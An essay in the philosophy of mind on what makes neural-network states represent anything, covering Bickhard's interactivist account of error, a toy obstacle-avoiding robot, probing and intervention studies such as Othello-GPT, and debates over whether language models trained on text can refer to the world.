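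He calls the view that all representations are encodings "encodingism". An encoding gets its content from another representation, and this chain cannot go on for ever, so some basic representation X would have to supply its own content. If X were also an encoding, it would represent whatever X represents, which specifies nothing. He concludes that encodingism is incoherent.

Bickhard thinks that training a network does not help, because it only produces another correspondence, this time between inputs and activations.

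Fodor tried to identify which cause a state represents without relying on an interpreter. Suppose a horse on a dark night activates your "cow" state. Fodor proposes that horses can do this only because cows do, whereas cows would activate the state even if horses never did. The state therefore means "cow" and not "cow or horse". Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. The poison fits the receptor only because the transmitter does, and not vice versa. Something has gone wrong in the cell, but we have no reason to say that the cell falsely represents a transmitter.

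Bickhard objects to functional theories because a frog knows nothing about its evolutionary history, so it cannot compare the pebble in front of it with whatever its ancestors' states were selected to signal. This is less convincing, because what makes a state false is a different matter from how its owner could find out. My belief that it rained on this spot ten thousand years ago today is true or false even though I can't check it. Bickhard could answer that I can have such a belief only because I can check many others, including beliefs about rain. That is plausible for people, but he needs a theory of how the checking starts.

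### From a flame to an anticipation

Bickhard begins with a candle flame, which keeps itself hot enough to burn, melts and vaporises its wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen. He calls the flame self-maintenant, and says that a process serves a function for a system if it contributes to the system's continued existence. Unlike a function that comes from past selection, a function in this sense depends only on what is happening now, so the heart of a lion that had just sprung into existence would already serve one.

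A bacterium can swim while the sugar concentration is rising and tumble into a new direction when it is falling. Bickhard calls it recursively self-maintenant because it changes how it maintains itself as conditions change, whereas a flame has no alternative when the wax runs out.

He finds the beginnings of representation here. Swimming helps the bacterium only in some surroundings, so swimming presupposes that the bacterium is in one of them. The bacterium contains no description of those surroundings, but the presupposition can still be false.

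A frog has more options. It may have a fly on one side, a worm on the other and a hawk's shadow overhead, so it needs states that indicate what it could do before it does anything. Bickhard's account of such a state has four stages:

1. Activity in the frog's visual system distinguishes one kind of surroundings from another.
2. This activity sets up an indication that a certain interaction is possible, such as flicking the tongue to the left, and that it will lead to a certain internal state.
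3. The frog carries out the interaction.
4. If it does not reach the indicated internal state, the indication was false, and this failure can affect what the frog does next.

The anticipated outcome has to be an internal state. If it were "a fly in the stomach", the frog would already need to represent flies, and the account would be circular. To anticipate an internal state, the frog needs only a pointer to it, which in computing is the address of another part of the system. A program can follow a pointer without representing anything in the world.

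Bickhard concludes that the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, not a fly. The visual activity in the first stage has no content by itself. He gives trained networks the same role, because they are good at distinguishing inputs and a system needs that to set up its anticipations.

This also gives him an answer to the old sceptical argument that nobody can step outside their own mind to compare a representation with the world. The frog does not have to, because it compares an anticipated internal state with the one it reaches. If the two differ, the frog can tell that something it presupposed was false, but not which presupposition it was.

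Representing an object requires a network of anticipations. A child can do many things with a toy block, such as turning it over, chewing it and throwing it, and each indicates that the others are available. This pattern survives when the child puts the block in a box, but not when someone burns it. Bickhard takes this idea from the psychologist Jean Piaget. It is a sketch of how a creature might represent a block, and is still far from explaining how one might represent an iceberg.

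### What the robot would have to do

Suppose the robot has a bumper, and its hidden unit sets up an anticipation that driving straight on will press the bumper. The anticipation holds in front of a wooden box but fails in sunlight, where the robot meets nothing, and at a thin curtain, which gives way. These outcomes match the content "something here would block the robot", and the robot could now detect for itself when the state is false.

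However, a robot that always turns away never tests the anticipation. Suppose it drives on in one in ten of the cases in which the unit is active. In 1,000 cases that makes 27 tests, of which we would expect 9 to end in a collision and 18 to meet nothing. With the earlier costs of 20 units of charge for a collision and 1 for a turn, the tests add

$$9 \times 20 - 27 \times 1 = 153 \text{ units}$$

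to the 470 that the robot used before, an increase of about a third. Detecting its own errors is worthwhile only if the robot can use the results, for example by learning that the unit is unreliable beside a window.

The bumper does not remove every ambiguity. If someone presses it with a finger while the robot is on an empty floor, the anticipation succeeds although there is no obstacle. Bickhard says that the disjunction problem does not arise for him, because he does not define content as whatever caused the state. But we can still ask whether the robot anticipates an obstacle or only pressure on its bumper. He accepts that an interactive representation does not uniquely specify what it represents, and considers this a strength. Further tests, such as approaching from another side, would narrow the content but never make it fully definite.

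### Epistemic autonomy

The robot could not learn about the pictures on the wall however often it bumped into things, because the engineer gave it no sensor that responds to them. It lacks what Cariani calls "epistemic autonomy", which a system has to the degree that it constructs itself and determines what information it exchanges with its surroundings. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask came close to building such a system in the 1950s. He grew metal threads between electrodes in a chemical solution and supplied more current to reward growth that responded to sound, until the device could tell two tones apart. Pask did not design the sensor, though he did decide that it should respond to sound.

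In *Epistemic autonomy in models of living systems* (1997), Prem used the same term for a system's ability to decide whether its own measurements are valid. Cariani's version is about what a system can measure, and a robot could have either ability without the other. For example, a robot that grew an ear might be unable to tell a real tone from a faulty reading.

Systems can sometimes judge a measurement without acting on it. Krystyna Bielecka, in *I err therefore I think* (2019), extends Bickhard's idea by requiring only that the system can detect inconsistency in its own information. If the infrared sensor indicates a wall and an echo sounder indicates open floor, at least one of them is wrong. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* argues that truth and falsity then become causally relevant, since a false state can lead to a correction. But two sensors can agree and both be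 wrong. If Macbeth had also hallucinated the feel of the dagger's handle, he could not have detected the error just by checking whether sight and touch agreed.

In *Towards Representational Autonomy of Agents in Artificial Environments*, Arnellos, Vosinakis and colleagues (2006) approach autonomy through the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs. For Peirce, a sign process involves a sign, an object, and an interpretant, which is roughly the sign's effect on whatever interprets it. Arnellos and colleagues use a framework of self-organising sign processes to show how grounded representations can emerge as an artificial agent interacts with its environment. In the robot, a high infrared reading could be the sign, the box its object, and the robot's readiness to turn the interpretant, so no person has to interpret the sign. Self-organisation would not satisfy Bickhard, though,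 unless the readiness could also turn out to be mistaken in a way that affected the robot.

### Four systems compared

| System | What it anticipates | What a failure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with fixed weights | nothing | nothing beyond the next input |
| Robot that keeps learning | the result of an action, if it has the right feedback | its weights |
| Network that predicts its next input | the next input | its weights, during training |
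| Deployed language model working on a task | the result of an action | the text it works from, until the task ends |

Suppose the robot with fixed weights turns away from a box, its left sensor still reads 0.9, and it turns again. The second turn doesn't show that the robot detected the failure of the first, because its network has no memory and would respond in exactly the same way to a new box. The network doesn't compare the second reading with an expectation about the first turn. Bickhard would say that the network distinguishes inputs but represents nothing for the robot.

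A robot that keeps learning may be able to detect its own errors, depending on its feedback. If it learns only from the charge it uses, it can improve its average performance without registering any particular turn as a mistake, because an unnecessary turn uses 1 unit, the same as a necessary one. The robot that tests its anticipations with a bumper does register particular failures. Bickhard describes a stronger version, in which a second system tries out changes to the first when an interaction fails and is mostly inactive when interactions succeed. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, the error signal comes from outside the network.

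A network that predicts its next input, as some of Meeden and colleagues' networks did, needs no trainer to reveal a mismatch between prediction and input, but the system has to use that mismatch. Prem built a network that learned which picture followed which, with links of strength 0.7 to 0.95 between successive pictures. To remove wrongly learned links, he made all links fade slightly at every step. Wrong links therefore disappeared without the network detecting that an expected picture had not arrived. Many predictive networks also stop comparing predictions with inputs when training ends. Bickhard holds that predicting the next input is not enough unless the prediction depends on what the system does.

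A language model's weights are frozen during use, but the model can still respond to failure within a task. Suppose a model working as a programming agent tries to open a file in a certain folder, and the computer returns a message that there is no such file. The message becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next step, so it may search another folder. The failure has then changed what the system does, and Bickhard's criterion does not require the weights to change as well.

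Two doubts remain. The first is that people wrote the error message in a language that already had meaning for them, so the model may be relying on content borrowed from them to recognise the failure. This doubt is weaker when the failure is a wrong number produced by a program the model wrote. The second is that finding the file does nothing to keep the model in existence, so on Bickhard's account of function it is unclear why failing to find it would be bad for the model. Bickhard does expect interactive representation to be possible in machines, but a machine that only detects failed actions has just part of what he describes.

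### Do language models notice their own mistakes?

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistakes into either a user's message or a model's own earlier output. The 14 models tested often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they could correct in a user's message, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spots by 89.3%. The models could therefore often identify errors in their own output, but did not reliably do so unprompted. Tsui suggests that training texts rarely show people correcting themselves, and that models learn to do it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the final outcome.

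Other experiments test whether models can detect their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, identified activation patterns associated with particular concepts. He added one of these patterns to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better on both kinds of test.

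Even a perfect score on Lindsey's test would not show that a model can detect misrepresentation. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and its internal state is the one that goes with Sydney. If the model reports having Sydney in mind, it describes its own state correctly, but that state still misrepresents Australia's capital. Similarly, the robot might have a second unit that accurately reports when the first is at 1.6, but this would not help the robot find out whether there was a wall.

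Lindsey also ran an experiment that comes closer to error detection. He put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said no, but it was more likely to accept the word as its own if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations. This suggests that the model compares its output with its earlier internal states. That is a real check within the system, but it tests only whether the word matches those states, and a word that matches can still be false. To detect that a state misrepresents the world, the model needs something that depends on the world, such as the result of an action or a second source of information.

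### Illusions, frogs and thermostats

*Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that a requirement like Bickhard's is unmotivated and too strong, because it excludes representations that researchers propose to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal, even after you have measured them, because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A natural explanation is that some state in your visual system represents the lines as unequal, and that your visual system cannot detect the error, although you can.

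Bickhard could reply that the relevant system is the whole person, who can check with a ruler. That reply works less well for an animal that is subject to a similar illusion and cannot measure anything. Frogs raise the same problem. According to Fodor, they go on snapping at small pellets, which suggests that they do not register their mistakes. Yet it seems natural to say that they represent something when they snap.

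Bickhard would probably reply that the requirement is easier to meet than it looks. In a passage headed "Trivial is Good", he argues that representation must have a very simple form, or evolution could never have started with it. Even a single cell could have the necessary organisation. A failed anticipation only has to make some difference inside the system that learning or evolution can later use. If the frog anticipates the internal state that follows a meal, a stomach full of pellets violates this anticipation whether or not the frog changes its behaviour.

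But this looser standard for detecting error also admits a thermostat, which keeps the heating on when the room has failed to warm up. Bickhard can exclude the thermostat on the grounds that its survival doesn't depend on the temperature, whereas a frog that fails to eat will die. But then self-maintenance, rather than error detection, distinguishes the frog from the thermostat. His demand that a system be able to detect its own errors is more convincing as a condition on content for the system than as a condition on all content. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the visual state misrepresents the lines whether or not anyone checks, but only a creature that can measure them can stop relying on that state.

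## Evidence from trained networks: information present and information used

We know what the robot's hidden unit does because we made up its weights. A real network may have billions of weights that nobody chose, so researchers have to search for states that might carry content and then find out what the network does with them, if anything. Theories of content disagree about what such findings mean, but we need the findings to apply most of the theories.

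### Reading a network's states

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's internal states. Suppose the robot has 50 hidden units and we want to know whether they carry information about boxes on the left. We let the robot drive around, record all 50 activations at 2,000 moments, and note each time whether there was a box on the left. The probe then learns to predict our notes from the activations alone, a procedure that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes for language models. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

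$$s = b + \sum_i v_i\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $v_i$ is the weight the probe gives it, and $b$ is a constant. The probe outputs "box" when $s$ is above zero. We train it on 1,500 of the moments and test it on the other 500. If there was a box on the left at half of the test moments and the probe is right on 98% of them, the hidden units carry information about whether there is a box on the left.

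A successful probe shows that an observer can extract the information, but not that the network represents boxes. We chose the property and supplied every label, and a probe for "strong infrared on the left" might score just as well. A powerful probe can also compute things that the network has not computed. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the objects in view, but Baker and colleagues point out that identifying them takes a lot of further processing. A large enough probe on the retina could learn to do that processing. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained network to see how much of the score is due to training.

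Finally, the network may not use the information. We could read the size of a box off the hidden unit that tracks it, although that unit has no effect on the wheels. Baker and colleagues separate four aspects of representation, and we can test the robot for each of them:

| Aspect | In the robot | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | activations vary with boxes on the left | a probe does better than guessing |
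| Usefulness | knowing about boxes helps to avoid collisions | compare the information with the task |
| Usable format | a weighted sum is enough to extract it | a linear probe succeeds |
| Actual use | the motors respond to it | an intervention changes the behaviour |

Whether information is useful depends on the goal. The texture of a maze's walls does not help a rat find food, but it may help the rat find a good place to climb out. Whether the information is in a usable format depends on what has to read the state. A good reason to prefer linear probes for neural networks is that each unit also starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear probe can read something from one layer, a unit in the next layer could too.

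### Changing a network's states

To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers change the state and measure the effect on the network's behaviour. Suppose there is a box on the left and the hidden unit is at 1.6. If we hold the unit at zero without changing the sensor readings, then with the earlier weights both wheels run at a speed of 1 and the robot drives straight. If we hold the unit at 1.6 on an empty floor, the robot turns right. Doing the same to the unit that tracks size does not change how the robot moves.

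This intervention shows that the state is a cause of the robot's behaviour, but it does not establish the state's content. Whether the content is "obstacle on the left", "strong infrared on the left" or the command "turn right", we would expect the robot to turn when we raise the activation. An intervention can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, so the result may be poor evidence of how the network usually works. An intervention is more informative when we can predict a specific, complicated change from the proposed content and the network makes exactly that change.

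### The Othello experiments

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Black and White take turns placing a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A square may change hands many times, so anyone reading a list of the moves has to work out who holds it now.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published *Emergent World Representations*, which studied a small language model called Othello-GPT. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of the squares played. Its only task was to predict the next move, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy on data that left out every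 game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy still predicted legal moves in the excluded games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the low error rate was not due to the probe alone.

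The researchers then chose a disc and adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the board with that disc flipped. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per test, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if the edit had not changed its predictions. The edits also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, so memory of similar games could not explain the result.

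### "Black" or "mine"?

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why the linear probes had done so badly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the network encodes each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes were right more than 99% of the time at the best layers.

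Changing the labels makes such a difference because a disc's colour depends on two things at once:

| Whose disc is it? | Who moves next? | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| the next player's ("mine") | Black | black |
| the next player's ("mine") | White | white |
| the opponent's ("yours") | Black | white |
| the opponent's ("yours") | White | black |

If we write "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1, and do the same for Black and White, the colour is the product of the first two columns. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, so it can't calculate this product. Any weight it gives to "mine" helps in the first row and hurts equally in the second. It can still recognise empty squares, so it only has to guess the colours of the discs. A full game starts with 4 discs and ends with 64, so the board holds 34 on average, and a probe that guessed their colours would misread about 17 of the 64 squares,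 or 27%. The original linear probes had done only slightly better than that.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by simple arithmetic on its activations. They shifted the representation of an empty square in the "mine" direction to make the square count as occupied by the player to move.

The researchers started with the categories black and white, which the rules and pieces of Othello suggest. The network's states were instead organised by "mine" and "yours", which suits its task better. A move is legal if it traps a line of "yours" between two of "mine", and this rule is the same for both players. With colours, the network would need one rule for Black and another for White. This is good evidence for Dorffner and Prem's claim that a network's categories need not match its designer's.

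But "mine" is also the researchers' word. The network predicts both players' moves and is on neither side, so "belongs to whoever moves next" would be a better description. The network's states can also be described in terms of colour, since a nonlinear probe could read the colours too. The relative description is better supported because later layers can read it directly, which is a fact about the network rather than about researchers' convenience. Even so, a category can be the network's own in this sense without the network having anything to gain or lose.

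If the probe classifies a square as "yours" when the disc is really "mine", the probe may have misread the network, or the network may represent the position incorrectly. The second explanation is better if the network goes on to predict a move that would be legal only if the disc were "yours". In that case, the state keeps its role in the network while being wrong about the game, as an account of misrepresentation requires.

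The results support theories that derive content from function, since training plausibly kept these states because they helped the network predict legal moves. They also fit Dennett's view, because treating the network as if it kept track of the board lets us predict how it will respond to an edit. Egan could accept every result and still call "disc" a gloss on a mathematical state. Once training has ended, the network cannot detect that it has the position wrong, so it does not meet Bickhard's requirement. The experiments also do not test whether the network has needs.

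Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. All of them learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", where "grounding" means matching a model's states to features of the board. This agreement makes it less likely that the Othello-GPT result was a fluke, but matching states to features does not explain what made those states about the board.

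### Good predictions from less than a full model

A network may predict well without representing what we would use to make the same predictions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the paths very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newton's mechanics. The forces it gave did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

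A simple case shows how this can happen. If a planet moves round a circle at a constant speed and we record its position at equal intervals, each position follows from the previous two:

$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos\theta \cdot x_n - x_{n-1}$$

Here $x_n$ is the planet's position measured from the centre, and $\theta$ is the angle it covers in one interval. If $\theta$ is 30° and the first two positions are (1, 0) and (0.87, 0.5), the rule gives (0.5, 0.87), which is correct. The rule stays correct as long as the planet keeps to its circle, yet it contains neither mass nor force. Nothing in a network using this rule would correspond to gravity, though an observer who knows physics might say that the network represents it.

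Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. When the networks were trained further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the correct next moves. The networks seem to have relied on only as much of the position as they needed for their task. This does not contradict the earlier probe results, because a network can carry information about the whole board and still depend on only part of it when it learns something new. For a functional theory, the finding suggests a narrower content than "the position on the board", perhaps "which moves the position allows". It is also a problem for anyone who infers content from successful behaviour, because in both experiments the behaviour alone would have suggested too much content.

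Networks with different internal organisation can produce exactly the same output. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), studied small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and the site bred new pictures from the networks behind them. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways unrelated to its parts.

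How a network formed can affect which states it has, even if its output is the same. This differs from the claim that history determines content. The two skull networks differ now, and changing their weights would reveal the difference, whereas Swampman and Davidson are physically identical. The experiment therefore does not support a historical theory over one that considers only present organisation, but it does show that both kinds of theory must account for the network's internal organisation. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models may also have the disorderly kind of organisation, but results from networks that produce pictures of skulls are weak evidence for that.

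Other researchers study which states a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) call these "verbalisable representations". Reporting a state is one more way of using it, so a state the model can report has a wider role than one that affects only a single kind of prediction. That wider role would matter on a functional theory. But a model can accurately report a state that is wrong about the world, as with the model that represents Sydney as Australia's capital.

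### Agreement between models

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing the structure of different models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* collects several examples involving language models trained only on text. Liétard and colleagues found that probes could predict the coordinates of cities and countries from such models better than chance, and that predictions were better with larger models. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical codes, and it could produce suitable codes for other colour words. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard found similar geometries in 12 language models and 14 models trained only on images.

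Huh and colleagues (2024) interpreted findings like these ambitiously, proposing that large models become alike because they all approximate the same underlying reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Researchers measure the likeness by comparing which inputs each model treats as similar. For example, two models agree if both place "dog" close to "wolf" and far from "car".

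Landau and Keren object that this agreement between models cannot determine what their states are about. Two models might agree perfectly on how similar dogs and wolves are, but their states could be about the animals, photographs of them, or how people write about them. The example of the map and the kettle has the same problem.

Chance can also produce apparent matches. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a property grows as models get larger. If we test each unit for a correlation with some irrelevant property, and random data pass the test 5% of the time, we would expect about 50 matches in a model with 1,000 units and 500 in one with 10,000. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this growth, many of the reported similarities disappeared, and the rest were mostly local. This evidence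 therefore gives modest support to theories of structural resemblance, but we can learn little from it about function, because comparing two models at rest does not show what either does with its states.

### Can a model trained on text refer to the world?

The board in the Othello experiments existed only as a consequence of the moves, but language models seem to write about things that exist apart from any text, such as coconuts and uranium. Bender and Koller (2020) imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in their place. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways.

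Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version appeared in February 2026. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding". A word may be linked to sensations, to other words, to what a partner in conversation takes it to mean, or to a store of facts. In each of these cases, one representation is connected to another, which leaves open how any of them connects to the world. The fifth kind, referential grounding, is the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. They argue that a state has it if it meets two conditions:

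1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world because they have seen it, measured it or heard about it from others, so texts carry information about it. Most of us have never encountered enriched uranium, but our thoughts can still be about it because we learned of it through a chain of people that leads back to those who have. Proponents of this argument say that a language model is one more link in such a chain. In a 2026 summary, they grant that a model still differs substantially from the biological case because it depends entirely on what others pass on.

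To consider whether richer data would remove this dependence, they imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. This network would link words to sights and movements better than any language model, but, like a language model, it would learn only from records of other people's encounters with the world.

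### Two ways to acquire a function

The second condition is harder to meet because a language model's immediate task is to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that training can still give the model's states functions that involve the world.

After the initial training, developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. If the judges consider only accuracy, they prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The adjustment then strengthens internal states that help the model give the right answer. Those states now have a standard of success that depends on Australia and not only on which words tend to follow which. A model that still sometimes answers "Sydney" fails by that standard, so it misrepresents Australia's capital.

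The second, more tentative argument is that predicting text may be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe the world than states to describe. If each of 1,000 facts can appear in 200 phrasings, a model could memorise 200,000 sentences or store the facts and phrasings separately as 1,200 items. Limited capacity favours storing them separately. Coelho Mollo and Millière take Othello-GPT as a clear example, since it tracked the position and used it to predict moves. But they admit that a game has fixed pieces and exact rules, and they expect the argument to hold only in limited domains. Vafa's networks, which predicted orbits very well without arriving at the forces that produce them, support this caution.

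On this account, CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, is a poor candidate for referential grounding, because it succeeds whenever it finds the right match. SayCan connects a language model to a robot, but the language model does not learn from the robot's successes and failures, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Newer robots that run on vision-language-action models are different, because training adjusts the model according to whether its actions achieve the goal. The small robot that learned from its collisions would also be a better candidate than CLIP, although it represents only obstacles.

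Like other historical theories, the account denies content to a network that got its weights by pure chance. It also implies that a network that went through only the initial training, but by luck ended up with the weights of a fully trained model, would have only the content that the initial training could give it. Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as minor as the later training should determine whether a network has intentionality, since the later training isn't why language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressive performance are separate matters, and that many simple organisms have states with content.

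### How well the argument works

Judges make mistakes, so training a model on their assessments does not establish that its states represent the facts. Suppose the judges assess answers to 100 questions and are wrong about 4 of them. A state that helps the model give the answers the judges believe leads to a reward all 100 times, while one that tracks the facts does so only 96 times. "What the judges believe" therefore fits the training better than "what is true", just as "wall or glare" fitted the robot's hidden unit better than "wall".

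A defender could use the reply that worked for the robot. The judges' beliefs mostly match the facts because the judges learned the facts, so the facts help explain why the training went as it did. But the facts affect the reward only through what the judges believe, which is the difficulty Dretske had with the magnetic bacteria. The difficulty is smaller when a computer checks the answer, for example by running a program the model wrote. Success then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program, although someone had to decide what the program should do.

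Other critics reject the whole approach. In a comment on the 2026 summary, Wolfgang Stegemann says that meaning comes from outside, from the people who write the texts, set the training targets and interpret the results. A thermometer also correlates with temperature, and he thinks more causal complexity makes no difference in principle. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asks what distinguishes a language model from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it does what they want.

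Stegemann is right that causal use is not the same as understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's states have content, and set aside whether it understands anything. People wrote the texts, which explains where the content came from but not whether the model's states now depend on an interpreter. A child also learns most of her words from people who already use them. Kryszak's question is harder. If an engineer tunes a controller until it keeps a tank at the right temperature, the controller's states seem to meet both conditions. Either they have content too, as some functional theorists would accept, or the theory needs another condition.

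Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding connects to the world but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* raises a different objection. The same words can express different things on different occasions. "I'll meet you at the bank" may be about money or about a river, and the speaker's intention settles which. If language models have no intentions, nothing settles what their sentences mean. This objection applies to claims about a model's sentences and doesn't directly affect claims about its internal states. If probes and interventions showed that a model was in a state connected with rivers when it wrote "bank", that state might help settle what the word meant, as the objection says an intention does, but only if the state already had content.

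Even if the argument succeeds, a model's states may not have the contents we expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that these contents could be partly or fully "alien", because a model's training is so unlike a human life. "Belongs to whoever moves next" is a mild example. A state in a larger model might combine things that nobody has a word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière also want any theory of content for networks to explain error, identify which states carry the content, and help us predict the effects of changing those states. Probes and interventions can contribute to all three, but an experiment cannot decide whether content requires that something be at stake for the system.

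### Content from a community of speakers

One could also start with a system's outputs and ask what connects them to their subject. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that a bank refuses a woman, Lucie, a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has 10 layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. It then explains that SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases scored by human assessors. With other training data, the same program might have learned to judge people's political affiliation instead.

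Cappelen and Dever answer with a form of externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's influential version, a name refers to a person because someone gave that person the name and others passed it on, even if later speakers know hardly anything about the person. Similarly, SmartCredit's outputs would be about credit risk because their causal history leads back to people who were assessing credit risk. Cappelen and Dever think existing versions of externalism fit human beings too closely, so they look for a more abstract one that could also apply to machines.

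This view allows for error. If Lucie always pays her debts, a score of 550 is wrong about her, even if no one at the bank finds out. A change of owner also does not change the content, as with the robot that the engineer sold.

However, the assessors' judgements had to be about creditworthiness before SmartCredit could learn from them. Externalism of this kind explains how content spreads through a community, but not where that content originally comes from. This matters little to Lucie, who wants to know what the number means and whether it is right, but it matters to anyone who asks whether the content is there for SmartCredit itself, since SmartCredit is no worse off when it misjudges her.

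The view also suits a network's outputs better than its intermediate states. Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. The bank may be right, but it has not checked. Researchers could look for a property that the number tracks, then change the number and see whose scores rise or fall. They might find that it tracks some mixture of income, late payments and French films that no community of speakers has ever needed to name.
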